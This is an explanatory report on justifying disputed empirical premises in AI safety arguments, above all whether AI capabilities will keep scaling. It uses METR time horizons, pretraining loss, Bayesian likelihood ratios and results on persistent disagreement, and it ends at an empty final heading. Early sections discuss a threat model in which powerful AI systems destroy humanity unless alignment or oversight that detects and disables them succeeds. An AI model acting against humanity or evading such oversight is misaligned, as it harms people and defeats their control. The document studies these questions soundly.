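# How contested empirical premises in AI safety can be justified when researchers disagree about which data are relevant

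## What is a contested empirical premise in AI safety?

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Many of its arguments concern systems that nobody has built yet, so they depend on factual claims about how the technology will develop. A contested empirical premise is a factual claim that a safety argument depends on and that informed researchers dispute. A prominent example is the claim that AI systems will keep growing more capable as developers scale them up with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. Researchers have plenty of data on AI progress but still disagree about this claim, partly because some of them think much of the data is irrelevant to it.

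### An argument with two premises

A premise is a statement that an argument takes as given in order to reach its conclusion. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, examine an argument for existential risk from AI that has just two:

1. AI systems will go on improving until they become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

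The conclusion follows from these premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways of doing so into four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Either would make the first premise false. The second premise is false if powerful systems have goals that lead them to leave humanity alone (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable systems that would harm humanity (oversight).

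To estimate the overall risk, the three philosophers treat the stories as layers of protection and ask how likely each layer is to work if the earlier ones have failed. Write s₁ for the probability of a technical plateau, s₂ for the probability of a cultural plateau given that there is no technical one, and so on. Then:

P(destruction) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

If every s is one half (a made-up number), the result is 1/16, or about 6%. Someone who puts the technical plateau at 90% but agrees about every other layer gets 1.25%, one fifth as much.

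Both premises depend on definitions as well as facts. "Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. Humanity counts as failing to survive if it goes extinct, nearly goes extinct, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices, but not if AI systems merely hold political control while people run their own lives. One objection to the first premise is that intelligence may not be a single quantity, in which case "more intelligent than humans" may have no clear meaning. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that the threat does not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and of weapons could be dangerous enough.

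Even with the concepts fixed, both premises depend on several factual claims. The first premise requires that no scientific barrier stands in the way and no lasting worldwide ban takes hold. The second requires that the goals of powerful systems will conflict with human goals, for instance over scarce resources, and that safety mechanisms cannot become reliable enough to catch every dangerous system.

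The argument uses scaling to support its first premise, but doesn't depend on it over long periods. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a period of a few thousand years, and note that some familiar doubts, such as a shortage of human-written text for training, may matter more for the next few decades than for millennia. Researchers could stop making progress with today's methods and find others in 2150. An argument for acting this decade depends on the narrower claim that the present way of building AI will keep working for a while.

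### Making the scaling premise precise

The claim that "capabilities will keep growing with scale" is too vague to test, because an enthusiast can count almost any new model as confirming it and a sceptic can count almost any blunder as refuting it. To be true or false, it has to specify which capability will grow, by when, and with what inputs.

People mostly measure AI capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets systems be compared. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, converts such results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures how long skilled professionals take on most of the tasks and runs the AI system on the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how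 the system's chance of success changes as the human time gets longer, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. The premise should include that restriction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a harder test in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees found none of the designs useful. A person can reasonably expect fast growth on checkable tasks while doubting it for work that depends on judgement.

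The inputs need to be defined just as carefully. In a narrow sense, "scale" means the computing power used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a wider sense, it also covers later training and better algorithms. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in December 2026, reports figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that illustrate why the choice matters. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), so it was better at predicting text. But o3 scored higher on Anthropic's internal capability index (149 against 137). Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, which he says can raise capability a great deal without changing the pretraining loss.

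A METR investigation at Anthropic raises the same problem. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up, with wide uncertainty, to the use of AI in the research. The speed-up supports the scaling premise only weakly if "scale" means computing power alone, but much more strongly if it also includes better algorithms, whether people or AI find them.

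Here is one version that is precise enough to be wrong:

> By the end of 2027, at least one AI system will have a 50% time horizon of 167 hours (about one working month) on self-contained software tasks that a program can score, provided that the computing power used in the largest training runs keeps growing about fivefold a year and algorithms become at least twice as efficient each year.

The growth rates come from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis by a large international group of experts. They put recent growth in training compute (computing power) at about five times a year and gains in algorithmic efficiency at two to six times. The proviso makes the claim conditional. If investors stopped funding this growth in 2027, the claim would be untested rather than refuted. That could happen, since Bengio and colleagues put the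 computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million each, with the next generation projected at $1 billion to $10 billion. Anyone who needs an unconditional forecast must also argue that the proviso will hold.

A complete version would also name the exact set of tasks. When METR revised its set, its measured doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026).

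The precise version is much narrower than the slogan. It could prove false by a few months even as capabilities kept growing, and a person could accept it and still doubt that AI will ever become extremely powerful. No single sharp claim captures everything people mean by capability scaling, so anyone making a safety argument has to specify which one it relies on.

### Why today's systems cannot settle the matter

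An observation is something somebody has seen or measured, such as a particular model completing a particular task. It is evidence for a claim if it should change how probable a person thinks the claim is. That depends on a linking assumption, which is a background claim that connects the observation to the claim, for example that test scores reflect ability at real work.

Much of the evidence for the scaling premise comes from scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to past models, that relate inputs to performance. A common form is L = aC⁻ᵇ, where L is pretraining loss, C is training compute, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10⁻ᵇ. Bengio and colleagues say that such relationships have held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They also stress that these are empirical regularities without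 a mathematical guarantee, and that they may break down beyond the range tested so far.

To go beyond that range is to extrapolate, that is, to extend a pattern past the data that produced it. Time horizons give a simple example. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose, for illustration, that the best system has a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026. Reaching a month-long horizon of 167 hours would then take about 2.8 doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, METR's measured rate for the period since 2024, the month-long horizon arrives around September 2027, and the premise is true. But when METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure, they found a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. At that rate, the month-long horizon arrives around August 2028, and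 the premise is false. METR measured both rates on real systems. Choosing between them requires judging whether the period since 2024 is a better guide than the longer run, and further tests of current models won't settle that.

The shape of the curve raises a similar difficulty. METR fits an exponential, which never levels off. A logistic curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. METR rejects the logistic fit because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and adds that with only the early part of such a curve, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but a much weaker reason to think that there is no ceiling, because a distant one would not show in the data yet.

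Growth in other technologies has stopped before. Bengio and colleagues mention passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. As an example of surprisingly fast progress, they note that models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

The general point, usually credited to David Hume, is that any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that they are alike in the respects that matter, and the observed cases cannot prove this. This causes little trouble in most sciences, because the next sample of copper is very much like the last. But developers intend future AI systems to differ from today's, with more compute and probably with training methods that do not exist yet. Observations of current systems can still be good evidence about later ones, but only together with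 an assumption about which similarities matter, and that assumption is often what people dispute.

### Four things to disagree about

People who argue about AI risk may disagree about values, the meaning of words, what the data show, or which data matter. These disagreements are easy to confuse.

Some disagreements about AI are about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared two guests' views on AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that conversational AI can measurably reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest the measurements, but objected that human company is preferable, which no loneliness survey can settle. In the debate over existential risk, however, the paper classed only about 11% of the underlying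 disagreements as evaluative, and about two-thirds as disagreements over causes or forecasts.

Researchers can also appear to disagree because they define a term differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 27% agreed. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Other writers use the term for AI that could replace most remote workers. A system might meet either definition without meeting the other, so two people could give opposite answers to "will we have AGI by 2030?" while expecting the same events.

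Many readers took METR's 2025 time-horizon study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, argued that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. This is an interpretation dispute, because both sides accepted the study as informative about how fast AI is progressing but drew different conclusions from it.

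In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour cut-and-dried tasks, because a machine has to be able to mark the answers, and that METR's chart is therefore badly misleading about messy real work. Naam prefers data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, which Naam reads as showing much slower growth. Someone who took this argument to its extreme could agree with METR about every number in the chart and still give it no weight as evidence about real work. They would have a relevance dispute with METR, a disagreement about whether an observation bears on the premise at all.

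The rest of this report is about disputes over relevance, which are easy to overlook even in careful work. Koçak and colleagues compare the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who points out that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. The two disagree about whether the historical pattern applies to risks of that kind. Koçak and colleagues classify this as a disagreement about facts, and they classify a similar dispute, over whether past automation is a guide to AI's effect on jobs, as a disagreement about forecasts. Their scheme has no separate category for disagreements about relevance.

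The omission matters in practice. Koçak and colleagues expect that people can update their forecasts as evidence accumulates, which is true if both sides accept the new evidence as relevant. Suppose that a defender of the scaling premise shows METR's chart to someone who thinks that such tasks provide no evidence about real research. Adding ten more models to the chart or narrowing its error bars will not help. The defender has to start from something that the sceptic already accepts. This might be a rule about evidence that the sceptic applies in other fields, or a verdict on a comparable case, from which the two could try to build a consistent set of principles and judgements (a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium). It might also be a test whose result both agree in advance to respect. If they share no such starting point, the defender may still be right about AI but cannot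 show it to this sceptic.

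## How does a dispute over which data are relevant differ from one over what the data mean?

Someone who accepts every number in METR's chart but gives it no weight as evidence for the scaling premise can sound a lot like someone who thinks it supports the premise a little. Neither reacts much when METR adds another model. But a hundred more models might persuade the second person, while the first would still be unmoved. Probability theory gives an exact way to state the difference.

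### Relevance as a change in probability

Write H for a hypothesis (here, the scaling premise), E for an observation, and K for everything else a person takes for granted. P(H | E, K) is the probability of H given E and K. E is relevant to H, given K, when:

P(H | E, K) ≠ P(H | K)

An observation is relevant to a hypothesis if, given a person's background beliefs, learning it changes how probable the hypothesis is. Two people with different background beliefs can therefore both apply this definition correctly to the same observation and disagree about whether it is relevant.

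Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false (a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1). With ¬H for "H is false", the rule is:

P(H | E, K) / P(¬H | E, K) = [P(H | K) / P(¬H | K)] × [P(E | H, K) / P(E | ¬H, K)]

The left-hand side is the odds of H after learning E, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, the probability of E if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of H, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged, so E is irrelevant. An observation can therefore be almost certain if H is true and still be worthless as evidence. For example, AI companies will surely publish enthusiastic announcements next year whether capabilities keep growing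 or stall.

In an interpretation dispute, both sides think the likelihood ratio differs from 1, but they disagree about its size or direction. If one person puts it at 4 and another at 1.5, a single result moves them from even odds to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. In a relevance dispute, one side puts the ratio at 1, so the result doesn't change that side's probability.

If the probability of a good result is the same whether or not the hypothesis is true, then so is the probability of a bad result, because the two add up to one. So anyone who calls a benchmark strictly irrelevant when models do well on it also has to ignore it when they do badly.

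A ratio of 1 can also come from two pieces of evidence that cancel. Suppose a high score has a ratio of 4, and the news that the developer trained the model on half of the questions has a ratio of ¼. Together they leave the probability of H unchanged, although each bears on H. Someone who says that the evidence "adds up to nothing" may mean that it cancels, not that the score is irrelevant to H.

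### Where the ratio comes from

A person's likelihood ratio depends on their linking assumptions, which are their beliefs about how a fact is connected to a hypothesis. *Evidence and Hypothesis* (Longino, 1979) argues that nothing is evidence for anything without such a belief. For example, a parent who sees red spots on a child's stomach will take them as evidence of measles if they think such spots are a symptom of measles, or of a gastric disorder if they think that is the cause. Somebody who associated red spots with good health would take them as a good sign. Against some backgrounds, Longino adds, the same fact is evidence "for no hypothesis at all". Longino compares the background belief to the oxygen a match needs to light, which people don't usually call a cause of the flame.

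Another example shows how a dispute over relevance can stay hidden. Two men walk into a house, see a grey hat on the bannister, and both conclude that Jones is in. One thinks that only Jones owns a hat in that shade of grey. The other thinks that only Jones throws his hat on the bannister that way. They agree on the observation and the conclusion, but if the hat had been on the hat rack, it would still have been evidence for the first man and not for the second. Two people who both expect AI capabilities to keep growing could likewise disagree about which data are relevant, and might not find out until the kind of data that only one of them relies on changes.

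Longino makes the same point about science. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley heated a compound of mercury and collected a gas in which things burned unusually well. He believed that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston into the air, so he took this as evidence that the gas was air that had lost its phlogiston and could absorb more. Antoine Lavoisier, who had given up the phlogiston theory, believed that metals combine with part of the air when they form such compounds. He took the release of the gas as evidence of a new substance, later called oxygen, and first worked this out from Priestley's description of the experiment. Longino uses this case to argue against the view that people with rival theories see different things and cannot share data. A believer and a sceptic can likewise agree on exactly what METR measured.

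The philosopher Carl Hempel proposed a purely formal test of whether evidence supports a hypothesis, which compares the sentence that states the evidence with the sentence that states the hypothesis. Longino replies that this test only works if both sentences use the same terms, and that in most interesting science they don't. Physicists, for example, use tracks in cloud chambers to support claims about electrons, and they need further beliefs to connect the two. Claims about AI doing real research also depend on further beliefs, because the data are mostly test scores.

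Any evidence for the linking assumption needs a linking assumption of its own, and so on. Longino concludes that evidence alone can never conclusively settle which assumptions are right, and that being objective therefore includes stating background assumptions openly so that others can criticise them. The regress matters less in a particular dispute, because two people only need to go back as far as an assumption they share.

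### A worked example

Longino mostly treats a background assumption as something a person either has or lacks. But people often half-believe one, and their likelihood ratio then also depends on what they think is going on if the assumption is false.

Three hypothetical people each start by giving H a probability of 0.5. AI models then begin to do well on a new benchmark. The linking assumption is that the benchmark tracks real ability, in which case a good result has a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. (All these numbers are invented.) One of the three, the believer, is sure of the link, so the believer's likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. One good result moves the believer to odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Ten good results multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, which is more than a million.

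The other two are sceptics who give the link only a 20% chance. They disagree about the remaining 80%:

- The noise sceptic thinks that the scores are probably random, so that a good result is a coin flip whether or not H is true.
- The training sceptic thinks that developers probably train their models to the test, so that good results have a probability of 0.8 whether or not H is true.

Assume that the truth of the link is independent of H, and that results are independent of each other once H and the right account of the benchmark are fixed. After n good results, the noise sceptic's total likelihood ratio is:

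(0.2 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.2 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ)

For the training sceptic, 0.8ⁿ replaces 0.5ⁿ. The three people's probabilities for H then develop as follows:

| Good results | Believer | Noise sceptic | Training sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.78 | 0.555 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.97 | 0.556 |
| Unlimited | approaches 1 | approaches 1 | approaches 0.556 |

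The two sceptics are hard to tell apart after one result, but after ten the noise sceptic nearly agrees with the believer, and their confidence in the link has risen from 20% to about 93%. A fair coin comes up heads ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so the results are strong evidence against the idea that the scores are random.

The training sceptic expected good results all along, so good results cannot count against the view that models are trained to the test. Instead, the sceptic's confidence in the link falls from 20% to 11%. The sceptic starts with four possibilities: link and H (0.1), link without H (0.1), training to the test and H (0.4), and training to the test without H (0.4). A long run of good results rules out only the link without H, because most results would be bad only in that case. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.9, of which 0.5 comes from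 possibilities where H is true, so the probability of H becomes 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. The likelihood ratio never exceeds 1.25, however many models pass the test.

The ceiling depends on how much the person trusts the link. If they give it a probability q, the ratio can approach 1/(1 − q) but never exceed it. Somebody who is 90% sure that the benchmark is sound, and whose only worry is training to the test, can't exceed a ratio of 10, or a probability of 0.91 for H, however many scores they see.

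The training sceptic needs a different kind of data. Suppose outside inspectors examine how the developers trained their models. The inspectors would clear the benchmark with a probability of 0.9 if it tracks real ability, and 0.1 if training to the test explains the scores. If they clear it after the ten good results, the training sceptic's probability for H rises from 0.556 to 0.76, which is more than a million further scores could raise it. A second, independent clearance raises it to about 0.96. Before any scores came in, the same clearance would have left the probability of H at exactly 0.5, because whether developers cheat on a benchmark has no bearing, by itself, on whether capabilities will keep growing. The clearance becomes relevant to H only once K contains the scores.

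### Why unlimited data may not produce agreement

Well-known theorems imply that people who keep watching the same data should end up agreeing. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* covers a result of this type, in which false hypotheses very probably lose their support as evidence accumulates. The statistician Leonard Savage argued for an early version in 1954, in which a person who updates by Bayes' rule and doesn't rule out the truth at the start will eventually learn it from informative signals. His version assumes that the person knows how probable each signal is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The training sceptic doesn't know this, and neither does anyone who is unsure what a benchmark measures.

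QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains a later theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two people follow the same endless stream of data, and agree from the start about which events have zero probability, their forecasts of all the future data will converge. This happens in the worked example too. After ten good results, the believer and the training sceptic both give the next model a 0.8 probability of doing well. They would take the same bets on every future score, even though one was certain of H and the other gave it a probability close to 0.5. They can still disagree about H because the theorem applies only to forecasts of the data, and H is a claim about something else.

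Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied what happens when people are unsure how signals relate to the truth. In the simplest version of their model, the world is in state A or state B, and two people with different starting beliefs watch the same endless public sequence of "a" and "b" signals. They treat the signals as independent draws with a fixed frequency, but are uncertain what that frequency would be in each state. The key condition is full support, meaning that each person gives at least some probability density to every possible frequency in each state. Both therefore think it possible, though perhaps very unlikely, that "a" signals are more common in state B than in state A.

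By the time a person has seen everything, the only thing that matters is ρ, the long-run share of "a" signals. Their final belief is:

P(A | all signals) = 1 / (1 + [P(B)/P(A)] × [f_B(ρ)/f_A(ρ)])

Here P(A) and P(B) are the person's starting probabilities, and f_A(ρ) is the density they gave in advance to a share of ρ if the state were A. An infinite amount of data reduces to a single number, ρ, and under full support ρ has a finite likelihood ratio. So nobody becomes completely certain, people's starting probabilities always affect their conclusions, and the two people never fully agree except by coincidence.

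Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that the permanent gap can be large even when the uncertainty is very small. For every standard model in which people know what the signals mean, there is some way to add a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty that leaves both people almost sure they will end up substantially apart, even though each is almost sure of learning the truth personally.

In their example, each person expects the signals to be informative, with a frequency in some narrow band, and gives a tiny probability to their being uninformative. The two bands are very close but don't overlap. If the observed frequency ρ lands in the first person's band, the first person becomes nearly certain of the state. The second person finds this frequency surprising, concludes that the signals were uninformative (a likelihood ratio of 1), and returns to their starting belief. If the two started at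 ⅓ and ⅔, they end up at least about ⅓ apart. The data have produced a relevance dispute between people who began with almost the same view of what the signals mean.

An example from Acemoglu and colleagues makes this behaviour seem less strange. A university president has to approve a promotion and has heard that a certain journal only publishes exceptional work. Five papers there by the candidate would impress the president more than three, but two thousand would make the president doubt what they had heard about the journal.

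The theorem shows that some small uncertainties destroy agreement, but not that all do. In one family of cases that the three economists work through, the outcome depends on the tails of each person's uncertainty, i.e. on how quickly frequencies become implausible as they get further from what the person expected. With thin tails, as in a normal distribution, even a surprising frequency fits one state far better than the other, so both people draw the same conclusion. With fat tails, as in a Pareto distribution, a surprising frequency separates the states much less sharply, and the disagreement lasts. Fat tails often arise when people are unsure about their model as well as about the state, as most people seem to be with AI benchmarks.

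When the uncertainty is small, the two people's beliefs can also come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate. In one calculation, with the uncertainty set at about one part in a thousand, the expected disagreement started to grow rapidly after around 30 observations. In the model, people see only one stream of signals. More information helps if it distinguishes possibilities that the stream leaves ambiguous, as the inspectors' findings do in the worked example.

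Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, reaches a similar result with a simpler model, in which each signal is the truth plus a fixed bias plus random noise. Averaging many signals removes the noise but reveals only the sum of the truth and the bias. If the average settles at 10, the truth might be 10 with no bias or 6 with a bias of 4, so people who disagreed about the bias at the start will still disagree about the truth. This holds even if the signals are unbiased, as long as people aren't sure that they are.

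### Is a relevance dispute just an extreme interpretation dispute?

A natural objection is that likelihood ratios form a continuous scale and 1 is just a point on it, so a person who assigns a ratio of 1 and a person who assigns 1.01 have basically the same view.

Formally, this is right. Very few people who call something irrelevant would defend a ratio of exactly 1 if pressed. The same issue arises in the raven paradox, where seeing a red shirt seems to confirm that all ravens are black, since the shirt is a non-black thing that is not a raven. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology*, the most popular response is that the shirt does confirm the hypothesis, but by such a minuscule amount that people mistake it for none. For the first good result in the worked example, the noise sceptic's ratio is 1.27 and the training sceptic's is 1.18, so by the strict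 definition both have an interpretation dispute with the believer.

But the size of the first ratio matters less than whether the ratio builds up as more data of the same kind come in. A fourth person might give each good result a ratio of only 1.05 and think that the results are independent given H. After a hundred good results, this person's total ratio is about 130. The training sceptic gives more weight to the first result, but their total ratio never gets past 1.25, however many follow.

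So it seems reasonable to call a dispute one about relevance when one side's total ratio would stay close to 1 however much of that data arrived. The boundary is vague because how close the ratio must be depends on the decision at stake. But the distinction is still useful, because the two kinds of dispute call for different work. If two people put the ratio for each good result at 4 and 1.5, ten such results bring their probabilities to 0.999999 and 0.98, and they can stop arguing. If one of them is a training sceptic, they should check the benchmark instead of wasting money running it on more models.

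Some disputes over what the data mean also persist, namely those over which way the data point, and this is more awkward for the distinction. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove that shared evidence pushes two people further apart in opposite directions exactly when the one who starts with the lower probability has a likelihood ratio below 1 and the other has a ratio above 1. (If both start with the same probability, either can have the lower ratio.) In their example, two polling experts, neither of whom makes a mistake, learn which candidates have won two parties' primaries. One expert thinks the first party's winner is the weaker of its two candidates, and lowers their estimate of that party's chance of winning the election from 5/12 to 1/3. The other thinks the same candidate is the strongest in the race, and raises their estimate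 from 7/12 to 2/3.

Such divergence need not be rare. *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern) reports simulations in which it was relatively common within the class of models studied. It can also affect several questions at once, which matters for an argument with more than one contested premise. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public information can drive people apart on every dimension of a disagreement.

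More data of the same kind can widen a dispute over meaning more than a dispute over relevance. Suppose one person reads each sudden jump in scores as a sign of rapid progress, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and another reads it as a sign that the test has leaked and real progress is slow, with a ratio of ½. If both start with a probability of 0.5 for rapid progress, after ten independent jumps the first is at 0.999 and the second at 0.001. A person who thought the jumps irrelevant would have stayed at 0.5. The remedy is much the same as for the training sceptic. The two need to find out whether the test leaked, because each relies on a different answer to that question.

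Persistence alone, then, doesn't show whether a dispute is about relevance or meaning. A dispute that sounds like one about relevance may not persist, as with the noise sceptic, who might well have said on the first day that the benchmark measures nothing.

### How to tell which dispute it is

It helps to ask both people, before the next result arrives, how probable a good result is if H is true and how probable it is if H is false. Asking only for their probability for H mixes their reading of the evidence with their starting point. If both people's ratios of the first probability to the second are clearly on the same side of 1, they have an interpretation dispute about how strongly a good result bears on H, and more results should help as long as neither of them expects the effect to level off. If the ratios are on opposite sides of 1, they disagree about whether a good result supports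 H or counts against it.

If one person's ratio is at or near 1, it helps to ask what they would have concluded from the opposite result. If a sceptic who dismisses METR's rising chart would have cited a chart that stayed flat for two years as evidence against the scaling premise, they can't call the chart irrelevant. They may still be consistent in giving the rise little weight. For the training sceptic, one good result raises H only from 0.5 to 0.54, while one bad result lowers it to 0.38, because it is a bad sign when models fail even a test their developers had probably trained them for.

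The next question is whether a hundred more good results would change their mind. If so, more testing is worthwhile. If not, the question becomes what would explain those results if H were false. The answer is usually a rival to the linking assumption, such as training to the test, a scoring rule that exaggerates progress, or (if the data are about older technologies) the view that AI is not the same sort of case.

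The last step is to find an observation for which the link and its rival lead to different predictions. If the rival explanation is that the model was trained to the test, researchers could test it on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, written after its training ended. Those who favour that explanation should expect the scores to drop, while those who accept the link should expect them to hold up.

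## Which observations count as evidence that AI capabilities will keep growing?

People who argue about whether AI capabilities will keep growing mostly rely on five kinds of data: how well models predict text, how long a task they can complete, how much they help with real work, where they still fail, and what resources developers put into building them. They disagree less about the data than about the assumptions needed to link each kind to future growth, and each of these assumptions has well-informed critics.

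### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave the token that really came next a probability of p₁ the first time, p₂ the second time, and so on for N tokens. Its pretraining loss is:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss under the name log-perplexity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The models were tested on OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the training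 data. From the same record, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

This is evidence for the scaling premise if lower loss brings new abilities. Pachocki supports that assumption with examples from past models. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step. Models with a loss below 0.8 have transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more such abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

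Pachocki also names several weaknesses of the measure, including that nobody knows how low loss can go. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss E, and the scaling law becomes L = E + aC⁻ᵇ. Developers can only reduce the part above E. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a quarter of that part if E is 0.3, and about half if E is 0.6 (both values of E are invented). Two people who accept the measurements and the link between loss and ability can still have an interpretation dispute about how big the advance was.

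In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the data but questions whether falling loss caused the jump in mathematical ability. Almost everything about AI models has been improving at once, so loss and ability would be correlated even if one contributed little to the other. Zvi also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI's models improved greatly in the almost three years between their releases. That progress came mostly from later stages of training. Someone who didn't count the years of flat loss as evidence against progress can still count the recent fall as strong evidence for it, if they think that models often improve without a fall in loss and that such a fall is rare without real progress.

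The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is also partly an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts it, but mentions a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this could have hidden some progress during the flat years. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model using OpenAI's test data and tokenizer, so companies can produce comparable numbers if they cooperate.

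A more basic objection is that prediction is not the ability people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers said a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. A model that predicted human writing perfectly would also predict the mistakes in it. But this objection is stronger against using loss to measure truthfulness than against using it as one sign of growing ability.

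### Time horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's latest time horizons. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

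Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure, partly because METR keeps running out of difficult tasks. METR expanded its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. When a model completes nearly every task, its time horizon depends on a handful of the longest ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a single modelling mistake in March, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

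Longer tasks would help, but timing two skilled people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of work. Many of the most important tasks, such as choosing a research direction, also have no answer that a program can check.

Time horizons support the scaling premise only if success on METR's tasks reflects ability at other work. METR's researchers introduced the measure in 2025 because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. They also listed ways in which their tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses that list to argue against them. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The AI never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to economise on scarce resources, and few of the tasks penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon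 replace a large share of knowledge workers.

Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people and that the sample was biased. METR could address this objection by timing more people, but doing so would not make the tasks less artificial.

Some evidence bears on whether progress carries over to other kinds of task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, around the time developers introduced reasoning models. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have aimed their recent training at such conditions. If so, the acceleration on other tests partly reflects what developers chose to train for. WeirdML scores still rose at a steady rate,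 so this result is evidence against a general acceleration but not against continued growth.

### Results in real work

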